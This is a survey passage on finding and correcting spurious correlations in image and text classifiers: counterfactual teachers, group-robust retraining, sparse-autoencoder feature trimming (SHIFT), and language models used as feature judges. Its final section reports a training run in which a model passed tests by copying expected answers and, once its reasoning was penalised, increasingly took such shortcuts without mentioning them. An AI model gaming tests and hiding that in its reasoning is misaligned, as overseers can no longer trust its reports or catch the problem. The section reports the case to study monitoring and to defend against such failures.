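The researchers warn that wrong or biased explanations from the user will produce a wrong and biased model. They originally called the user's values "ground-truth" explanations, but a later account of the method, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), more accurately calls them "prior knowledge". It adds that users can supply these values one example at a time or write a rule that assigns them automatically. A penalty also works only as well as the explanation method behind it, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that such penalties can improve a heatmap far more than they improve the model.

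### Teachers who accept or reject altered images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* describes *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), in which a human teacher compares each image with a counterfactual, such as a version altered to change the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the person pictured still isn't smiling and only a watermark has become bolder, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. Adding many such images weakens the link between watermarks and smiles. The teacher needs to know what a smile is but doesn't have to suspect the watermark, which partly answers the objection that explanations only help people who already have a suspicion.

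To isolate what the teacher's judgement contributes, the researchers compared four teachers on pictures of a small square. The model was supposed to classify the square's brightness, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it. The teachers were:

- a human
- an *oracle*, a network that had learned the task from data without the correlation
- a program that knew where the square was
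- a random teacher, which accepted or rejected images by the equivalent of a coin toss

After one round, the first three had all improved the model, the oracle most of all. The random teacher reduced it to chance performance. The improvement therefore depended on the decisions about the extra images, not only on having more of them.

The comparison with the random teacher probably exaggerates the value of good judgement, because random decisions add wrong labels that harm the model. Another experiment, with a stronger correlation, gives a fairer baseline. Adding randomly altered pictures without a teacher raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD with the oracle reached 94.5%. Some of that gap may come from altering the images in ways that target the model's mistakes, rather than from the teacher's judgement. Seeing whether a square has become brighter also takes no expertise,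 so these results don't show how well human teachers would do with X-rays.

The researchers choose which version of the model to keep by its *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered images that the teacher accepts. This measures agreement with the teacher, so a model that uses a shortcut can score highly if the teacher wrongly thinks the shortcut is legitimate.

### Comparing the corrections

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to correct an image classifier. All four require *group labels*, which give each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature.

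- **DFR** (deep feature reweighting) retrains the model's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole model and gives extra weight to the groups it does worst on.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction that represents the spurious feature in the model's internal activity, as concept activation does, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the model with a penalty for responding to that direction.

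They made the task hard on purpose. Most datasets had 1,000 images, and the rarest groups had eight images for training and two for choosing between versions of the model. The table gives the average accuracy across the groups, in percent, for six of the nine versions of the data:

| Task (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
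| Bright squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same, with the tint skewed in one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

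CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but it made no difference in the fifth row. The researchers couldn't find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

This reproducibility study is less independent than usual. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and CFKD's scores on five of the nine versions are identical to those in that paper. CFKD came first on two of the four new versions. An oracle again stood in for the human expert, so the results show how CFKD performs with nearly perfect judgement, and real experts would presumably do worse. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses fresh images but here had to reuse ones the model had already memorised.

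The other four methods depended heavily on group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. It failed on four of the nine versions, including both blond-hair versions. Even where it worked, they usually had to draw the groups by hand. Only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one rare group of faces belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's score on smiles fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and its score on follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model.

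Some of SpRAy's failures revealed features that nobody had planted. It sorted some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels for these features, so they could not test whether the models relied on them.

Choosing between corrected models was another weak point. With two images from a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a bad model can easily get both right by luck. Trying more settings makes it more likely that at least one bad model will do so. The shortage of images that break the link therefore makes it harder to test models as well as to correct them.

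### When removal makes a model worse

The main objection to removing spurious features comes from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020). We expect removal to lower accuracy on data where the shortcut still works, but the paper shows that accuracy can fall even on balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each spurious feature. Removal can also affect some groups more than others and make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features.

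The proofs cover linear models that can fit the training data in many ways. In an invented example, the right answer is always 2*a* + *b*, and a spurious feature *s* always equals *a* + *b*. The only training example has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *s* = 1 and the answer is 2. Many formulas fit this example, and training picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. With *s* available, that formula is *a* + *s*, which equals the right answer, 2*a* + *b*. Without *s*, it is 2*a*, which is wrong whenever *b* is not 0.

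In a new case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the right answer is 3. The formula with *s* gives 3, and the one without it gives 2. The spurious feature helped because it carried information about *b* that the training example did not provide. In another group, where *s* equals *a* − *b*, the formula with *s* gives 1 and the one without it still gives 2. Removing *s* therefore hurts the first group and helps the second.

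Khani and Liang also propose a remedy based on *self-training*, in which one model labels extra examples and another learns from those labels. In the invented example, the formula with *s* could correctly label a case from the first group with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 as 1. A second model without *s* could then learn 2*a* + *b* from the two cases. Khani and Liang found that their method removed spurious features without affecting overall accuracy. But overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy rises for one group and falls for another, so a developer still has to check each group separately.

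### Features that pass every test

A feature that the model uses can be unacceptable even if it improves accuracy and predicts the answer everywhere it is tested. For example, the pneumonia model's rule about asthma would hold at any hospital with the same treatment policy, and an applicant's sex would predict hiring decisions at every company whose recruiters share the same bias.

Biologists tell "primordial" ovarian follicles from "growing" ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. In the dataset of 1,507 images, a rule that used only size would be right 82% of the time. The link between size and cell layers is a normal part of follicle development, so it would probably hold in healthy rats at any laboratory.

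Researchers count the follicles to find out whether a chemical given to rats harms the ovaries of their female offspring. If the chemical changed the size of the follicles without changing their stage, a model that relied on size would miscount them in the animals the study was about. Tests on untreated rats wouldn't reveal this, even if many laboratories took part. To foresee the problem, someone would have to know what the counts were for and realise that the chemical might affect size.

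## Language models as subjects and as judges

When a shortcut such as follicle size predicts the label throughout the available data, collecting more of the same data won't remove the correlation. With language models, researchers can sometimes interpret the internal features that a classifier uses and switch off the ones that shouldn't matter. They can also use a second language model to interpret these features, in which case that model supplies the background knowledge.

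### Switching off gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). They tried it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier worked from the internal activity of Pythia-70M, the very small language model mentioned earlier. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

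1. They used sparse autoencoders to split Pythia's activity into features.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's error *m* would change if each feature's activity *a* were 0. The simplest estimate is −*a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*, and they used a more accurate version that averages over several values of *a*. This left 67 features with large effects.
3. They read each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
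4. They set those 55 features to zero. As an optional extra, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives percentages. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if gender had no influence.

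| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers' judgements worked as well as choosing features using labelled, balanced data, and better for the worst group. This is an advantage over most of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared, because those needed labelled examples that break the link, and Marks and colleagues had none. However, Marks and colleagues had created the bias themselves, so they knew to look for gender. The experiment is good evidence that people can remove a known shortcut this way, but much weaker evidence that they would discover one.

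The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 blog post, describes a simpler method that deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on what is left. This classifier got 93.7% of professions right, and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. However, it used an earlier layer of Pythia than SHIFT did, and on SHIFT's layer, deleting words gave 86.5%.

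The post also separates the 55 features into ten that respond to individual words as they enter the model and 45 from later stages. Switching off only the ten gave 72.3% accuracy in the worst group, while switching off only the other 45 gave 58.5%. SHIFT therefore seems to have worked largely by making the model ignore words like "she", which doesn't require much insight into how the model works.

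### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and said it would give research on them a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected a classifier limited to a few readable features to pick up fewer spurious correlations than a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses all the model's internal activity.

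The opposite happened. With about 20 features, the restricted classifier was nearly perfect on held-out requests from the same sources but noticeably worse on requests from new sources with new jailbreaks. The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 even on the requests from new sources.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the researchers noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this cleaning also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise.

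Samuel Marks, first author on the SHIFT paper, objected to the experiment because nobody had read the features and decided which ones the classifier should use. In an online exchange, he argued that a fair test would let people approve or reject features based on what they mean, as SHIFT does.

The two sides also disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. On whether it is useful for discovering spurious correlations, he wrote, "I'm not sure that it is." He thought the impressive part of SHIFT was that it removes a known correlation when no labelled data can isolate it. For example, a model trained on human ratings might learn to give the answer it believes is correct or the answer the rater believes is correct. If the two agree throughout the training data, the ratings can't distinguish them,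 but the model's internal features might.

He conceded that the biography task was easier than expected, since deleting words had worked, and said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because developers could usually create examples that separate the two features if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. That is probably true of professors and nurses, but it is less obviously true when the raters themselves can't tell which answer is correct.

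A member of the DeepMind team told Marks that most of the good uses of sparse autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses. The question marks support this view. So does the point, made in a reply to the SHIFT blog post, that a person has to know about a bias before deciding which words to delete.

But sparse autoencoders may not be needed for discovery either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human-written text. A single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers then applied an ordinary linear classifier to millions of words of other text, and punctuation again activated it most. They could therefore have found the flaw without the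 autoencoder.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for classifiers built on sparse autoencoders across more than 100 datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say promising early results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had since moved from trying to understand models completely to work that it could test on current models.

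### Scores that don't predict interventions

People who use sparse autoencoders often choose which features to examine by how closely each feature's activity correlates with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) showed in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such a score generally can't determine the effect of switching the feature off.

Suppose features A and B are always active together in ordinary text. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B will give the same answers on every ordinary sentence, so any score based on those sentences will be the same for both. Switching off A will change the first model's answers but not the second's.

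In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the overall results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, predictions from gradients got the direction of the change right 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 17 to 35% for predictions from a linear probe.

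The probe scored worse than a coin toss, probably in part because it used only the last position in the sentence. It therefore predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier words.

SHIFT largely avoids this problem because it selects features by their estimated effect on the classifier. The result is more troubling for anyone who picks out a feature by correlation, reads its name, and concludes that the model relies on it. Selecting features by effect doesn't help with the second step of the check, because a gradient can show that a feature affects the answer but not whether it should.

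### Replacing the human judge

A person can read 67 features by hand, but larger models can have millions. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each feature, Claude received four worked examples, the five passages that activated the feature most strongly and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender, profession and other concepts. The program switched off influential features that Claude rated as unrelated to profession.

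The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two judges agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean that Claude and the researchers agreed on 72% and 79% of the examples.

That is moderate agreement, and the true agreement may be lower. The researchers had revised Claude's instructions after looking at the examples on which it disagreed with them, and they don't mention using new examples for the final comparison. They also don't report how often two people would agree, so some of the disagreement may come from features that are hard for anyone to judge. Claude's typical mistake was to give a score of 0 to a feature that was related to the concept. In SHIFT, that mistake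 can remove a feature the classifier needs.

Karvonen and colleagues used the method to compare autoencoders. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off features achieves:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

For the original human-judged SHIFT, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Scores with and without Claude's judgements were highly correlated (*r* = 0.81), so the judge made little difference to the ranking of autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, leaves the judge out to avoid its cost and "potential biases". Instead, it selects features with a classifier trained to predict the spurious signal. This requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

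The score has proved unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) followed four autoencoders through training. The score fell during training when the test switched off 500 features, and it still fell for two of the four when the test switched off ten, a standard setting. Taken at face value, this would mean that training made the autoencoders worse.

Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. When the test switched off many features, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to score lower. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose with training on average, but their training runs were much shorter. Chanin recommends not using the score. A good score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has separated gender from profession, though these results don't show that removing features by hand fails.

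### Judging a feature by its name

A language model often judges a feature from a short description that another language model wrote, so a bad description can lead even a sensible judge to the wrong conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places and people with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge that relied on this description would probably reject the feature. Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite problem in near-random autoencoders, whose features received convincing descriptions.

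Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether a language model could pick out features that would keep working on new data. For each of three tasks, they took the eight features that best separated the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described these features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the test sentences were in French, and the researchers had told o1 to mark down features that would be spurious after the change of language.

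The model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. But the living-room feature responded to the phrase in English and not in French, with an AUC of 0.99 on the original sentences and 0.64 on the French ones. The description did not include this, so most people would have ranked the features the same way.

Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. The third result is unclear, because the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the classifier needed all eight features. Either way, the gains were small compared with the drop in accuracy on the new data. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious features weren't the main problem, and that even relevant features didn't transfer well.

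### Searching data and image classifiers

Recent tools use language models only to describe features and leave the judgment to a person. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for spurious correlations in a collection of texts before anyone trains a model on it. They run each text through a language model whose autoencoder has about 61,500 named features and record which features are active. A program then looks for pairs of features that often occur together but have names with very different meanings. This removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", and leaves odd ones such as French text and emojis.

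To test the tool, the researchers added ten texts with a planted correlation, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The tool recovered the planted correlations. A language model given the same texts and asked for unexpected correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

In real data, the tool found that offensive language was correlated with mentions of race, gender and religion in a set of internet comments. In the data used to train a model called Tulu 3, it found that maths problems in a particular format were correlated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to use the phrase in response to that format. Jiang and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which correlations matter, but the filter would discard a harmful correlation between two features with similar names before the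 user saw it.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers, using only their output probabilities. The search starts from a short description, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator makes a picture from it, and the classifier gives the probability of the chosen class. One language model suggests how to change the description to raise that probability, and another rewrites it. The program also generates pictures from individual words in the best descriptions to see which ones raise the probability on their own. It repeats this up to 1,000 times for each class. Each repetition takes about 15 seconds, so a single class can take more than four hours.

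For "snorkel", the search found water, waves and sea animals more than the snorkel itself. For "space bar", it found scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible. In Singla and Feizi's study, crowd workers had judged all five of a network's main features for "space bar" to be spurious. The agreement is encouraging but not independent, because Carnemolla and colleagues took their classes from a list already sorted into spurious and non-spurious using that study.

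They also tested the descriptions on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Without using any training images, UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Correcting the classifier did require the training images, which they sorted using these words before retraining. The retrained classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with correct group labels. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.0%.

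UNBOX does not use a language model to judge whether water is a proper reason to call something a waterbird. Carnemolla and colleagues recognised the background problem because it was already well known. They list human validation among their contributions but report no study with people. They acknowledge that the search works poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as the texture of the leaves behind howler monkeys. The image generator may also cause problems, because a picture of someone typing will often include a space bar even if the description doesn't mention one.

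### Whose background knowledge?

A language model learns mostly from human-written text, so as a judge it probably supplies whatever is widely written about a subject, which can go well beyond common sense. For instance, a language model would almost certainly have learned that lisinopril treats high blood pressure, and could have flagged the model that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised.

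A language model judge may lack information about a particular dataset. If it is given only the name "heart rate", it can't detect that one hospital's staff entered normal values as 0. Someone who already knows this would have to include it in the judge's instructions.

The judge may also have learned the false associations that people write about. If clinicians' books and articles link staring eyes in drawings with suspiciousness, a model trained on them may well accept the link. This matters most when the judge and the model it examines learned from similar text. If both associate nurses with women, the judge might consider the feature reasonable. None of the studies here tested for such shared errors. Most used a much larger model from a different developer as the judge, and UNMASK also checked its edits with a second developer's model, but different developers train on much of the same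 text.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of spurious features. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given spurious feature only 0.8% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could all miss the same 20%, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Disagreements between models and people can be hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained wrong labels, so they had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, while native English speakers in an earlier experiment had disagreed with 13%. The models may have caught mistakes that people overlooked, or they may apply a stricter standard of grammar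 than most speakers do. The researchers treated the models' vote as correct, which assumes the first explanation.

### Written reasoning as a sign of shortcuts

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without an autoencoder or a second model to name the features. If a model writes that it will pass a test by copying the expected answer into its code, the reader knows it is taking a shortcut (scoring well without doing the task as intended). But the reasoning is an explanation, and like any explanation it can be unfaithful.

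Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop alone would have been misleading evidence of success.

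The penalty made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and could not have noticed the unmentioned ones. Finding those requires checking what the model did.
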